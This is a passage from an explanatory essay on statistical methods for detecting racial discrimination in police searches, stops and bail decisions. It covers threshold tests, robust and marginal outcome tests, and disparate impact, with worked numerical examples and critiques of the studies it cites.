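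An early response was that the problem would disappear in practice. In a model that the economists Knowles, Persico and Todd published in 2001, drivers weigh the benefits of carrying contraband against the chance of a search, and officers weigh the value of a find against the cost of searching. In equilibrium, the hit rate equals the threshold. As Simoiu and colleagues note, critics objected that the model requires every driver to know exactly how likely the police are to search him. Researchers can study marginal cases directly in courts that assign cases to judges at random, but police stops lack this random assignment because officers choose whom to stop.

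It might seem safe to trust the two tests when they agree. Simoiu and colleagues show that it isn't, using two invented groups of drivers, red and blue:

| | Search rate | Hit rate | Threshold if both groups are about equally hard to read | Threshold if blue drivers are easier to read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red drivers | 71% | 39% | 30% | 30% |
| Blue drivers | 64% | 44% | 35% | 25% |

Officers search red drivers more often and find something less often when they do, so both tests indicate discrimination against red drivers. That is correct if the threshold is 30% for red drivers and 35% for blue drivers. But the same rates could arise with a threshold of 25% for blue drivers, if their risks were more spread out. Officers could then rule out many blue drivers, which would lower the search rate, and be fairly sure about many of the others, which would raise the hit rate. This could easily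 happen in practice. For example, innocent people who expect the police to mistreat them may act as nervously as guilty people do, which makes it harder for officers to tell who is guilty in their group.

### The threshold test

Simoiu and colleagues respond by estimating the risk distributions and the thresholds together. Their threshold test assumes that the records come from the following process:

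1. Each stopped driver has a risk p, drawn from a risk distribution specific to the driver's race r and the police department d. This is a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. It has a mean φ and a second parameter, λ, that sets how tightly the risks cluster around the mean.
2. The officer searches the driver if p ≥ t, where t is the department's threshold for that race.
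3. A search finds contraband with probability p.

Each choice of φ, λ and t implies a search rate and a hit rate. Fitting these rates to the recorded ones gives a range of plausible values for each threshold.

For a single race in a single department, the records cannot settle the matter, because there are three unknowns and only two rates. Four races and 100 departments give 1,200 unknowns and 800 rates. The test therefore restricts how the risk distributions can vary:

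φ(r, d) = logit⁻¹(φ_r + φ_d) and λ(r, d) = exp(λ_r + λ_d).

Here logit⁻¹ turns log-odds into a probability. Each race and each department has its own adjustment, but there is no separate adjustment for each combination of the two. The gap between Black and white drivers in the log-odds of carrying contraband must therefore be the same in every department. This reduces the unknowns to 606. The thresholds can still vary by race and department, although the model pulls estimates based on few stops toward the average for that race.

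In North Carolina, the average estimated threshold was 15% for white drivers, 13% for Asian drivers, 7% for Black drivers and 6% for Hispanic drivers. The estimate for Black drivers is the least certain, but its 95% interval (3% to 10%) is still well below the one for white drivers (14% to 16%). The interval for Asian drivers overlaps the one for white drivers, so the threshold test does not support the outcome test's finding of discrimination against Asian drivers.

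The tests disagree most clearly in Raleigh. Officers there searched 4% of the Black drivers they stopped and 2% of the white drivers, and found contraband in 16% of searches of Black drivers and 13% of searches of white drivers. By the outcome test, Raleigh's police discriminated against white drivers. The threshold test infers a search threshold of 6% for Black drivers and 9% for white drivers, which means discrimination against Black drivers. The lower threshold is consistent with the higher hit rate because the test also infers a risk distribution with a longer upper tail for Black drivers. It estimates that the share of drivers with a risk above 20% is four times as large among Black drivers as among white drivers.

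Nobody knows the true thresholds in Raleigh, but Simoiu and colleagues give three reasons to believe the threshold test. First, the benchmark, outcome and threshold tests all find discrimination against Hispanic drivers in the city, which makes the outcome test's result for Black drivers the anomaly. Second, bias against white drivers would contradict earlier research on traffic stops. Third, the longer tail has a likely explanation. Stops of Black drivers were three times as likely to lead to a search prompted by the sight of suspected contraband, and such searches succeed 52% of the time. The third reason is the strongest because it relies on information that the model did not use. Results for Hispanic drivers are only indirect evidence about Black drivers, and the earlier research will not persuade anyone who doubts it.

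Pierson, Corbett-Davies and colleagues (2017) found the same pattern in a larger dataset in *A large-scale analysis of racial disparities in police stops across the United States*. They collected records of more than 60 million stops by state patrols in 20 states, about half of which had usable data on search results. The hit rate was 28% for both white and Black drivers and 22% for Hispanic drivers, so the outcome test found bias only against Hispanic drivers. The inferred thresholds were 20% for white drivers, 16% for Black drivers and 14% for Hispanic drivers. Again, the difference between the tests seems to come from a small number of Black drivers with a very high inferred risk.

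Pierson and colleagues also looked at Colorado and Washington, which legalized recreational marijuana at the end of 2012. Searches fell substantially for every group, but the thresholds for minority drivers remained lower than those for white drivers. The average threshold fell for every group, though not always by a statistically significant amount. One possible explanation is that officers had not adjusted to the new law and kept searching people who were probably carrying something the old law banned. Like a judge who overestimates a group's risk, such officers would seem to have a lower threshold than they intended.

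### How far to trust the estimates

Real officers do not apply one exact threshold to everyone of the same race. To see whether this matters, Simoiu and colleagues simulated stops in which the threshold varied at random, with a standard deviation of up to five percentage points. The estimated gap in thresholds between white drivers and Black or Hispanic drivers persisted. It also persisted when they analyzed the real stops separately by year, time of day, age and gender. As a placebo test, they replaced race with the day of the week or the season and, as expected, found only small differences between thresholds.

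The gap might also arise because the law requires less evidence for some searches, such as those of people on probation. If Black and Hispanic drivers are more likely to be on probation, officers could lawfully search them at a lower average threshold. Simoiu and colleagues reran the test using only searches that officers justified by probable cause, a high legal standard, and leaving out any that might have been due to probation. The thresholds rose to 40% for white drivers, 38% for Asian drivers and 21% for Hispanic drivers, but only to 8% for Black drivers.

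They could not rule out that officers suspected different crimes. Suppose officers require less suspicion to search for cocaine than for marijuana, and suspect cocaine more often when the driver is Black. Black drivers would face a lower average threshold even if officers applied the same standard for each drug regardless of race. Thresholds may also differ between neighborhoods within a department, for instance because a search takes less effort where many officers are already on patrol.

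A different objection is that the answer depends on the shape of the assumed risk distributions. *Fast Threshold Tests for Detecting Discrimination* provides a partial check, because its authors replaced the beta distribution with one that is easier to compute. In their version, the officer sees a signal x that summarizes how suspicious a person looks. Among unarmed people, x follows a bell curve centered on 0. Among armed people, who make up a share φ of the group, the curve has the same width but is centered on δ. An officer who knows this can turn the signal into a risk:

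p = 1 / (1 + ((1 − φ)/φ) · exp(−δx + δ²/2)).

A higher signal always means a higher risk, so a cut-off for x is also a threshold for p. Suppose 10% of a group is armed, δ is 2, and officers frisk everyone with a signal of at least 2. They then frisk about 2.3% of the unarmed people and half of the armed people, which is 7% of the group, and find a weapon in 71% of the frisks. By the formula, the threshold for p is 45%. Because these calculations need only areas under a bell curve, the time to fit the model fell from nearly two hours to less than a minute.

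The data covered 2.7 million stops of pedestrians in New York City between 2008 and 2012. Within precincts, the thresholds for frisking Black and Hispanic pedestrians were consistently lower than those for white pedestrians. The fast and slow versions of the test produced thresholds with a correlation of 0.95, so the choice between these two families of curves made little difference. Adding random variation to the thresholds in artificial data steadily lowered the estimates, but the racial gap remained, so the ordering of the groups is more reliable than the level of any threshold.

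Still, both versions assume that race and location affect risk separately. Goel helped develop the threshold test, but he and Gaebler object that it is sensitive to the exact form of the model and that the data alone do not determine its estimates. The records of the red and blue drivers, for example, fit opposite conclusions, and one can choose between them only by making an assumption about the risk distributions.

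### The robust outcome test

Gaebler and Goel offer a simpler alternative, which they call the robust outcome test. It finds discrimination in searches only if officers search a group more often and those searches succeed less often. If only one condition holds, the test is inconclusive. For loans, the conditions are that the bank approves applicants from the group less often and that those it approves repay more often.

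The red and blue drivers show that this combination can mislead, so the test needs an assumption about the risk distributions. Imagine lining up everyone whom the police stopped, from the safest to the riskiest. The assumption is that, moving along the line, one group makes up a steadily growing share of the people at each level of risk. It rules out a group that is overrepresented at both ends. Statisticians call this the monotone likelihood ratio property. Translated from loans to searches, the theorem states that if the property holds for groups A and B, and

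Pr(d = 1 | B) > Pr(d = 1 | A) and Pr(Y = 1 | d = 1, B) < Pr(Y = 1 | d = 1, A),

then t_B < t_A, so officers search group B at a lower threshold. The theorem also requires that both groups have members at every level of risk and that officers search some people in each.

The proof uses two consequences of the property. Call the group whose share grows along the line the riskier group. At any common threshold, its search rate and hit rate are both at least as high as the other group's. Suppose the two inequalities hold for group B but its threshold is not lower than group A's.

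- If B is the safer group, officers would search it no more often than A at a common threshold. Raising B's threshold can only reduce its search rate, so B's search rate cannot be higher than A's.
- If B is the riskier group, its hit rate would be at least as high as A's at a common threshold. Raising B's threshold can only increase its hit rate, so B's hit rate cannot be lower than A's.

Either way, one of the two inequalities fails, so B's threshold must be lower. At least one of the two older tests therefore always correctly identifies the group with the lower threshold, but when the tests disagree, an analyst cannot tell which one is right.

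The test can fail when one group's outcomes are easier to predict than the other's. Gaebler and Goel give an example in which a bank again lends to everyone with at least a 50% chance of repaying. It approves 50% of applicants in the red group, of whom 62% repay, and 38% in the blue group, of whom 67% repay. The robust test finds discrimination against the blue group, although the bank applies the same threshold to both groups. The blue group's chances of repaying are more spread out, so it is overrepresented among both the most and the least likely to repay.

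For two different beta distributions, the property holds exactly when the curves cross once. The distributions that Simoiu and colleagues used for the red and blue drivers satisfy it when the thresholds are 30% and 35%, but not when they are 30% and 25%. An analyst with only the search and hit rates could not tell whether the theorem applies.

Gaebler and Goel describe their assumptions as substantially weaker than those of the threshold test. They are weaker about the shape of the distributions, since the robust test doesn't require any particular family of curves. But the threshold test allows risk to be more spread out in one group than in another, which can violate the monotone property, so neither set of assumptions includes the other.

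Gaebler and Goel checked how realistic the property is by estimating risk distributions from data on online loans, COMPAS scores, New York police stops and law students' bar exam results. It held approximately in all four. The estimates are rough because they use only recorded information and, for loans and frisks, models trained on people whose outcomes were known. The researchers then simulated decision makers with many pairs of thresholds. When the robust test was conclusive, it was nearly always right, while the ordinary outcome test often indicated discrimination against the group the decision maker favored.

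However, the robust test often gives no answer. If one group carries contraband much more often than the other, its search rate and hit rate will usually both be higher, even if officers discriminate moderately against one of the groups. The theorem also extends to officers who make random errors, as long as they are about equally sensitive to risk in both groups. The test could still give a wrong answer if a decision maker judges risk less precisely in one group, like the judge in the earlier example who misreads group B's risk at random.

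Gaebler and Goel applied the test to 2.8 million stops by 56 California law enforcement agencies in 2022. They included only agencies that had stopped at least 1,000 people from each of the three groups they compared, and excluded some kinds of stops, such as those of people officers knew to be on probation. They found discrimination against Black people at 33 agencies and against Hispanic people at 32, and the results were inconclusive in nearly all the other cases. Using the outcome test alone, they would have concluded that about a third of the agencies searched white people on weaker evidence than Black people.

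The California results depend on the monotone property, which Gaebler and Goel could not check there because officers recorded many details only when they carried out a search. Gaebler and Goel rely on the New York data, where the property held approximately. The test also gives only the direction of a gap, not its size. By the same rule, the North Carolina figures would show discrimination against Black drivers in 57 departments and against white drivers in one, and leave the other 42, including Raleigh, undecided.

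*Bias at the Borderline* (Ibrahim, Rahwan and Zaki, 2026) applies the test outside policing, to paper acceptances at a machine learning conference. Among borderline papers with the same reviewer scores, the conference accepted those without an author from a top-25 institution slightly less often. But the robust test gave no evidence that these papers faced a higher bar, because they did not do better afterward than the others.

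### People whom the police never stopped

All the tests of searches and frisks include only people whom officers stopped, so the comparison is distorted if officers discriminate in choosing whom to stop. Suppose officers encounter 1,000 white and 1,000 Black pedestrians. In each group, 100 people have a 20% risk of carrying a weapon and 900 have a 2% risk. Officers stop everyone with a 20% risk, as well as 100 of the low-risk white pedestrians and 400 of the low-risk Black pedestrians. They then frisk everyone they stopped who has a risk of at least 10%.

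In a hypothetical example, officers frisk 50% of the white people they stop and 20% of the Black people, and the hit rate is 20% in both groups. A benchmark test would suggest bias against white pedestrians, and an outcome test would find no bias. The frisk threshold is the same for everyone, but neither test detects that officers stopped 300 more low-risk Black people. Something similar may have happened in New York. In the data that Gaebler and Goel used, stopped white people were more likely to have contraband than stopped Black people, and the researchers think discrimination in the initial stops is the likely reason.

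Zhao, Keele and colleagues (2020), in *A note on post-treatment selection in studying racial discrimination in policing*, derive a correction for studies of police use of force. It multiplies the ratio between the groups' rates among stopped people by a bias factor:

bias factor = (odds that a stopped person belongs to the minority) / (odds that a person whom officers encounter does).

The same formula works for frisks. In the example, the ratio of the frisk rates is 0.20/0.50 = 0.4. Black pedestrians make up 500 of the 700 people stopped (odds of 2.5) and half of the people encountered (odds of 1). The corrected ratio is 0.4 × 2.5 = 1, so a Black pedestrian and a white pedestrian who come across an officer are equally likely to be frisked.

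The correction can be large. If 80% of the people stopped but only 25% of those encountered belong to a minority, the bias factor is 12. In New York, Zhao and colleagues estimated that ignoring this problem could understate the effect of race on the risk of police violence by a factor of ten or more. But they had to use population and police-contact surveys to approximate encounters, and neither counts people officers see and leave alone. *Causal inference and racial bias in policing* (2024) argues for using data on people's movements instead.

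*Fast Threshold Tests for Detecting Discrimination* extends the threshold test to the decision to stop someone. It uses about 723,000 New York stops in which the officer suspected a weapon. It assumes that officers are equally likely to encounter anyone who lives in the precinct, so it uses census data for the racial mix of the people they encounter. The inferred thresholds were about 6% for white pedestrians, 2% for Hispanic pedestrians and 1% for Black pedestrians. Halving or doubling the assumed white share of the people encountered hardly changed these figures, partly because searches of white people found weapons much more often, regardless of the assumed racial mix.

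That check covers errors in the racial mix of a whole precinct, but officers in the same precinct may encounter different people. Suppose one officer stops anyone with a risk of at least 2% and patrols mostly Black blocks, while a colleague uses a threshold of 6% and patrols mostly white blocks. Neither officer treats the races differently, but the threshold inferred from the precinct's records would be lower for Black pedestrians. Whether the department discriminates would then depend on how it assigns officers to blocks and what standards it lets them use.

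Leavitt, Bowers and Miratrix (2026), in *Sequential Sensitivity Analysis for Multiple Assumptions*, study a version of this problem in police use of force, using records of New York stops from 2003 to 2013. If officers discriminated in stops to a plausible degree, there was a substantial racial disparity in force. But fairly small differences in how likely officers were to encounter minority civilians could explain the disparity without any discrimination in the use of force. Census data show that most patrol areas are varied enough to make such differences possible. Leavitt and colleagues claim only that police records cannot rule out these differences, not that they exist.

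### Comparing stops in daylight and darkness

The veil-of-darkness test is another way to study stops. It compares stops at times of the evening that are light in one part of the year and dark in another. After dark, an officer has more trouble seeing a pedestrian's race before deciding whether to stop them. Yuan and Ye (2026), in *The Cross-Context Threshold Test*, combine this test with the threshold test, using 146,491 of the New York weapon stops.

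They first ran the ordinary threshold test separately on stops in daylight and in darkness. The estimated risk distributions for the same racial group were very different, although nightfall should not suddenly change how many people carry weapons. Their new test therefore uses one risk distribution for both conditions. It also requires each group's threshold to be no higher in darkness than in daylight.

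The requirement about thresholds is hard to justify. It stands in for the idea that thresholds for different races should move closer together when officers cannot see race. Yuan and Ye offer a proof that lower thresholds imply this, but they do not. If the threshold fell in darkness from 6% to 5% for white pedestrians and from 5% to 1% for Black pedestrians, the gap would grow from one percentage point to four. The requirement also excludes cases where officers who stop Black pedestrians on weak evidence in daylight become more selective when they cannot see who is Black, which is an obvious way for the gap to close.

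In a simulation with 50 precincts and known thresholds, the new test recovered the thresholds less accurately than the ordinary one, even though the simulated data satisfied both of the new test's assumptions. Yuan and Ye write in their introduction that the new test recovers them more accurately. They attribute the ordinary test's advantage to overfitting, but overfitting should make estimates of the true thresholds worse. The new test did identify more of the biased precincts than the ordinary test, which missed many, and it had a higher F1 score, a measure that also penalizes false alarms.

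On the real New York stops, both the new test and the original threshold test indicated that, overall, officers set a lower bar for stopping minority pedestrians than white ones. The new test also flagged some precincts that the original had not. Given the simulation results, the new test seems more useful for choosing which precincts to investigate than for measuring their thresholds.

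## Inferring bail judges' thresholds from randomly assigned cases

Police records do not show which searches were close calls, so the tests for searches rely on assumptions about risk distributions. Researchers can avoid this problem in bail courts that, like New York's, assign cases almost at random, because every judge sees a similar mix of defendants. If one judge is slightly more lenient than another, the defendants whom only the more lenient judge would release are close to the threshold. The share of these defendants who reoffend shows roughly where the threshold is.

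### Finding the marginal defendants

Suppose two judges each decide the cases of 1,000 white and 1,000 Black defendants, with these results:

| | White | Black |
|---|---|---|
| Strict judge releases | 600 | 500 |
| Of these, reoffend | 70 (11.7%) | 70 (14%) |
| Lenient judge releases | 700 | 600 |
| Of these, reoffend | 100 (14.3%) | 90 (15%) |
| Extra releases by the lenient judge | 100 | 100 |
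| Extra people who reoffend | 30 (30%) | 20 (20%) |

Nobody can pick out the 100 extra white defendants individually, because each defendant goes before only one judge. But since the judges see similar people, an analyst can subtract one judge's totals from the other's. Let R be the share of a group that a judge releases, and M the share that she releases and that then reoffends. For each group,

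marginal rate = (M_lenient − M_strict) / (R_lenient − R_strict).

For white defendants, this is (0.10 − 0.07) / (0.70 − 0.60) = 0.30. Economists call it an instrumental variables estimate. It assumes that the choice of judge affects reoffending only through release, and that the lenient judge would release everyone the strict judge would.

The white defendants whom only the lenient judge releases have risks between the two judges' thresholds for white defendants, and their average risk is 30%. The average for the corresponding Black defendants is 20%, so these judges jail Black defendants at a lower risk. Comparing only the people near the threshold is called a marginal outcome test. The ordinary outcome test, which compares everyone a judge releases, would suggest that the lenient judge is harder on white defendants, because the Black defendants she releases reoffend slightly more often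 than the white ones (15% against 14.3%).

The two judges' thresholds must not be too far apart. If one judge has a threshold of 20% for everyone and the other 40%, the white defendants whose risk falls between those thresholds might have an average risk of 35%, and the Black defendants 25%. The test would then find a ten-point gap between white and Black defendants even though both judges are unbiased, which is the same infra-marginality problem on a smaller scale. This error shrinks when there are many judges whose release rates are close together.

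### Bail judges in Miami and Philadelphia

*Racial Bias in Bail Decisions* (Arnold, Dobbie and Yang, 2018) applied the test to 256,253 cases, about 163,000 from Philadelphia and 93,000 from Miami. Philadelphia has full-time bail judges, while the Miami judges in the study are trial judges who take a weekend bail shift once or twice a year. The researchers measured each judge's leniency separately for white and Black defendants, using the judge's other cases from the same year.

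They estimated the gap in two ways. The instrumental variables method gives more weight to some judges, including those with more cases. The other method fits a curve relating marginal misconduct to the release rate, finds each judge's position on it, and weights all judges equally. Marginal white defendants had a higher rearrest rate than marginal Black defendants, by 22.2 percentage points with the first method and 23.1 with the second. In a 2017 version of the paper, the researchers estimated the gap at 19.8 points and reported the two rates separately, at about 25% for white and 5% for Black defendants. They calculate that the distance between judges could distort the instrumental variables estimate by at most 1.1 points.

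As in the invented example, the gap does not show in the averages. The *Online Appendix* (Arnold, Dobbie and Yang, 2020) reports that release raises the rearrest rate by an average of 18.1 points for white defendants and 18.8 for Black defendants, which would suggest a slight bias against white defendants.

The size of the marginal gap is very uncertain. The standard error of the first estimate implies a 95% interval from about 2 to 42 points. The gap is 26.3 points in Miami but only 4.5 in Philadelphia, where the interval runs from about −31 to 40. The evidence of bias therefore comes mostly from Miami's weekend judges, although Philadelphia supplied nearly two-thirds of the cases.

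Arnold, Dobbie and Yang think the most likely cause of the bias is a stereotype that exaggerates the danger of releasing Black defendants. In their data, Black defendants were about 1.5 times as likely as white defendants to be rearrested for a violent crime, and people may overgeneralize from such differences in the most serious risks. They found bias among both white and Black judges, but less among full-time and experienced judges. They found no bias against Hispanic defendants.

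This evidence is weaker than it sounds. The estimated gap between non-Hispanic and Hispanic white defendants is 2.8 points, but its interval runs from about −26 to 32, so a large bias remains possible. The 2017 version describes the intervals for white and Black judges as "extremely large". Comparing full-time with part-time judges also means comparing Philadelphia with Miami, which may differ in other ways.

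### Judges who weigh more than risk

In the published paper, a judge is biased against Black defendants if her threshold is higher for white defendants than for otherwise identical Black defendants. Canay, Mogstad and Mountjoy (2020) proved in *On the Use of Outcome Tests for Detecting Bias in Decision Making* that marginal outcomes, even if known exactly, cannot establish this bias when the threshold also depends on something besides race.

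For example, suppose a judge believes that jail does less harm to people with long arrest records, perhaps because fewer of them have a job to lose. Her threshold starts at 40% and falls by five points for each prior arrest, whatever the defendant's race. Suppose also that police arrest Black people more readily, so a Black defendant's risk is ten points lower than a white defendant's with the same number of arrests.

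| Prior arrests | Threshold for everyone | Risk if white | Risk if Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 30% | 20% | 10% |
| 3 | 25% | 25% | 15% |
| 4 | 20% | 30% | 20% |
| 5 | 15% | 35% | 25% |

The judge's marginal white defendants have three prior arrests and a risk of 25%, while her marginal Black defendants have four and a risk of 20%. The test therefore indicates bias against Black defendants, although she applies the same schedule to everyone. She would jail a white defendant with three prior arrests but release a Black defendant with the same number.

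The test can also get the direction of bias wrong. Suppose instead that Black defendants have a risk 14 points higher than white defendants with the same record, and that the judge's threshold for them is six points lower. Her marginal Black defendants then have one prior arrest and a risk of 29%, while her marginal white defendants still have a risk of 25%. The test would indicate bias against white defendants.

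Neither example requires the two groups to have different numbers of arrests. An analyst could account for arrests, since court files record them, but a judge may also react to things that aren't in the file, such as a defendant's demeanor or family.

Canay and colleagues show that the test is valid if a judge's threshold depends only on race and on characteristics the analyst can observe. The difference between the marginal outcomes then equals the difference between the thresholds. Economists call this the extended Roy model. If the threshold depends on race alone, it is the model of Valera and colleagues, in which each judge has one threshold per group. The extended Roy model requires that judges respond to unrecorded facts only as signs of risk, and that their prediction errors not vary with those facts. Rambachan and Ludwig's evidence of prediction mistakes in New York is a reason not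 to assume that the second condition holds.

Arnold, Dobbie and Yang considered whether judges pursue other goals. Their results were similar when they counted missed court dates as well as rearrests. Marginal white defendants were no more likely than marginal Black defendants to have a formal job in the four years after the hearing, so a wish to protect employment does not seem to explain the gap. They also argue that other goals would hardly matter more to inexperienced judges. Canay and colleagues respond that these checks address only considerations correlated with race, but uncorrelated ones can also invalidate the test.

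In September 2020, Arnold, Dobbie and Yang corrected their definition, writing that the original was "insufficiently precise". A judge now counts as biased against Black defendants if her marginal white defendants face a higher threshold than her marginal Black defendants. The correction did not change the estimates. The test is valid under this definition by construction, because a marginal defendant's risk always equals the threshold he faces. But the definition compares defendants who may differ in more than race, so the judge with the arrest schedule counts as biased under it. Canay and colleagues point out that Becker's theory concerned workers who were otherwise identical.

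### What unequal marginal outcomes rule out

Hull (2021), in *What Marginal Outcome Tests Can Tell Us About Racially Biased Decision-Making*, defends a narrower interpretation of the test. Suppose a judge accurately predicts the risk of misconduct from race and whatever else she notices, and applies a single threshold t to her predictions. Her marginal defendants of both races then have a predicted risk of t, and because her predictions are accurate, a share t of each group will commit misconduct. If the shares differ, either her predictions are inaccurate or she is not applying a single threshold, whatever information she has.

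Hull calls any departure from this pattern racial bias, even if it comes from mistaken beliefs or from attention to an outcome other than the one the law prescribes. The Becker Friedman Institute uses the term more narrowly, saying in a summary of the paper that bad guesses about risk are not necessarily evidence of racial bias.

The test becomes more informative if an analyst can also estimate how marginal risk would change as the judge released more people. A judge who ranks people accurately releases the safest first, so her marginal risk rises with her release rate. Hull combines the two kinds of evidence:

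| | Equal marginal outcomes | Unequal marginal outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal risk rises with the release rate in both groups | Accurate predictions, common threshold | Accurate predictions, group thresholds |
| Marginal risk does not rise in both groups | Biased beliefs or another goal | Biased beliefs or another goal |

These labels describe a judge's decisions, whatever her reasons for them. The judge with the arrest schedule jails white defendants with a risk of at least 25% and Black defendants with a risk of at least 20%. A judge who uses arrests only to estimate risk, and who has those two thresholds, makes the same decisions. Both judges fall in the upper right cell of Hull's table. Canay and colleagues would call only the second judge biased, and they reply to Hull that data which fit both descriptions cannot show which is true.

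Either of the two judges could jail one more white defendant at 25% risk, release one more Black defendant at 20% risk, and prevent more crime with the same number of people in jail. Such a swap is possible whenever marginal outcomes differ between groups. Whether a judge was wrong not to make it depends on her reasons and on whether the measured outcome is the only thing that should count.

Hull's approach also has an advantage when judges overlook information. A judge might forget to ask about housing but predict accurately from everything else and use one threshold. If her decisions were compared with predictions that include housing, her threshold would seem to vary with where defendants live, and she would not fit the model that Canay and colleagues require. Under Hull's definition she is unbiased, and she passes the test.

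However, a decision maker can pass this test while treating groups very differently. Hull describes research by Feigenberg and Miller on Texas state troopers, who seemed to search almost at random among drivers with similar recorded characteristics, but searched minority drivers more often. The troopers passed because marginal searches were about equally successful across groups. But an additional search was no less likely to succeed than earlier ones, which suggested that they were choosing drivers almost at random.

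A different objection applies to policies that people can anticipate. Lee, Pai and Vohra (2021), in *Outcome Tests for Policies*, consider a police chief who announces search thresholds before drivers decide whether to carry contraband. A chief with no preference between groups would take deterrence into account, so the best thresholds could produce different marginal outcomes if the groups respond differently. The correct test would have to estimate how much each group's behavior changes with its threshold. This problem is more serious for a department's policy than for a single judge, whose decisions defendants could hardly anticipate before their arrest.

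### Avoiding both kinds of error

Many decision makers worry about being too harsh as well as too lenient. Low and Pistaferri (2025), in *Outcome Tests and Screening Errors*, study this for disability insurance in the United States, where examiners decide who receives benefits. The labels are reversed here. Y = 1 means that an applicant really is disabled, so a high probability leads to the good decision. An examiner can wrongly deny a disabled person, at cost c₁, or wrongly pay someone who is not disabled, at cost c₂. Paying a disabled person has value u_TP, and denying someone who is not disabled has value u_TN. If benefits cost b and the budget constraint gives each dollar a weight of λ, the examiner should award benefits when the probability of disability exceeds

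τ = (u_TN + c₂ + λb) / (u_TN + u_TP + c₁ + c₂).

Apart from the budget term λb, this is the same kind of fraction as the general threshold for detention. Wanting to avoid both errors is therefore consistent with the threshold model and only affects where the threshold lies, as long as the weights do not depend on facts the analyst cannot see. Thresholds can also differ without any taste for discrimination. For example, women may receive lower benefits because of shorter work histories, which would lower their threshold.

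Low and Pistaferri accept Canay and colleagues' objection but consider it less serious when analysts can see nearly everything the decision maker sees. Disability examiners work from an application file and do not meet the applicant, while bail judges see the defendant in person.

They also argue that the ordinary outcome test can miss discrimination even if men and women have the same distribution of estimated risk. In their example, half the applicants of each sex are disabled, and the threshold is 50% for women and 41% for men. The examiner denies 67% of the women and 53% of the men. In both groups, 57% of the denied applicants are not disabled and go on to work, so the outcome test does not detect the discrimination.

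This example violates their assumption that examiners estimate risk accurately, so it is better read as a warning about examiners who misjudge applicants. The examiner's average estimate is about 41%, although 50% of applicants are disabled. Among applicants whom the examiner gives a 5% chance of being disabled, about three-quarters actually are. If the estimates were accurate and had the same distribution for both sexes, a higher threshold for women would always raise the share of disabled people among the women denied, and the outcome test would detect it.

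They also warn that the outcome may depend on people other than the decision maker, a problem that affects marginal tests too. If employers discriminate against women, fewer of the women denied disability benefits will find work, and examiners will appear to have denied women who were too disabled to work. Similarly, in bail cases, if the police are more likely to rearrest Black defendants who commit a new crime, the records overstate the risk of marginal Black defendants, and the test understates bias against them.

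Low and Pistaferri propose a conditional benchmark test, which compares benefit denial rates among people with the same predicted disability. The prediction uses the examiner's information and survey answers about health. They report strong evidence of taste-based discrimination against women. The surveys cover people whether or not they received benefits. Courts have no comparable data because they observe pretrial misconduct only among defendants who were released, a problem known as selective labels.

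### Judges who rank defendants differently

The subtraction in the first example works only if both judges rank defendants of the same race in the same order. Suppose instead that the lenient judge releases 150 white defendants whom the strict judge would jail, each with a 30% risk of reoffending, and jails 50 whom the strict judge would release, each with a 10% risk. She releases 100 more defendants than the strict judge, and 45 − 5 = 40 more reoffend. The formula gives a marginal rate of 40/100 = 40%, although nobody they disagree about has a risk above 30%.

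The calculation gives a negative weight to the 50 people she jails. If the judges rank Black defendants in the same order and the marginal rate for those defendants is 30%, an analyst would find a ten-point racial gap that comes entirely from the judges' disagreement about white defendants.

Economists call the requirement monotonicity. Arnold, Dobbie and Yang apply it separately to each race, so a judge may be relatively lenient with white defendants and relatively strict with Black defendants. Judges satisfy it if they know every defendant's true risk and have one threshold per group, but they generally don't if they differ in skill, because the better judge releases some safe people whom the other would jail and jails some risky people whom the other would release. Angelova and colleagues found large differences in skill among judges in another American city, and Hull notes that judges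 in New York also seem to vary considerably.

Canay and colleagues' objection still applies when the requirement is met. If every judge used the arrest schedule from the earlier example, but each started it at a different level, they would all rank defendants alike. Analysts could then measure the marginal outcomes correctly and still find a racial gap, even though each judge applies the same schedule to everyone.

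Hull suggests an experiment that would avoid comparing judges with one another. Researchers would persuade a judge to release more people in a random set of cases and look at the outcomes of the additional people released. Feigenberg and Miller did something similar without an experiment by tracking changes in each Texas trooper's search rate over time. Their results were close to those from comparing troopers, which suggests that the assumption needed for that comparison caused little error in that setting. Where neither approach is possible, researchers have to make other assumptions about how judges differ.

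### Disparate impact in New York

Arnold, Dobbie and Hull take this last route for New York City, but also measure something broader than a difference in thresholds. They compare release rates between white and Black defendants who would behave the same way if released. They call the difference disparate impact, after a doctrine in American law under which a practice can be illegal because of its effects, whatever its purpose. In the leading case, *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), a company required a high school diploma for promotion, although having one had little to do with job performance. For bail, the researchers treat the risk of misconduct as the only legitimate reason to jail someone.

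This comparison requires each group's average risk. If a judge released everyone, the share of her defendants in each group who reoffended would be that group's average risk. No such judge exists, so the researchers plot misconduct among released defendants against judges' release rates and extend the trend to a release rate of 100%. This step does not require judges to rank defendants in the same order.

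Suppose that in the first example the trend leads to an average risk of 20% for white defendants and 25% for Black defendants. The lenient judge's record then splits as follows:

| | White | Black |
|---|---|---|
| Would reoffend | 200 | 250 |
| Of these, released | 100 (50%) | 90 (36%) |
| Would not reoffend | 800 | 750 |
| Of these, released | 600 (75%) | 510 (68%) |

The gap in release rates is 14 points among people who would reoffend and 7 points among those who would not. Weighting these gaps by how common each kind of defendant is gives a disparate impact of 8.6 points. The remaining 1.4 points of the overall 10-point gap come from the difference in average risk. If the gap were zero for both kinds of defendant, the judge would satisfy equalized odds.

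In New York, the release rate was 6.8 percentage points higher for white defendants than for Black defendants. By the most conservative estimate, 4.2 of those points, or 62%, were disparate impact. Comparing only defendants with similar criminal histories and charges would have reduced this figure by 0.7 points. As with police searches, adjusting for such factors can hide part of the disparity.

At least 87% of judges had some disparate impact. It was larger among judges who were strict, who saw a smaller share of Black defendants, or who were not newly appointed. In Miami and Philadelphia, by contrast, bias was greater among inexperienced judges, but the two studies measure different things. A judge who applies the same threshold to both groups can still have a disparate impact if one group has a higher average risk, so experience might reduce errors about race without reducing disparate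 impact.

The New York researchers then use a model to look for the causes of disparate impact. In the model, each judge has a threshold for each race and sees a noisy signal of how a defendant would behave. The precision of the signal can vary by judge and by race, so judges may rank defendants differently. However, the researchers have to assume particular shapes for the model's distributions. The estimates show both racial bias and statistical discrimination. Black defendants had a higher average risk, which increased disparate impact, and judges had less precise signals about them, which reduced it.

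Poor information can help a group whose average risk is below the judge's threshold. A judge who knows that her signal is weak relies more on the group's average. If the average risk is 20% and her threshold is 30%, with a worthless signal she would release everyone in the group. Better information would lead her to jail some of them. In a group whose average is above the threshold, less precise signals would lead her to jail more people.

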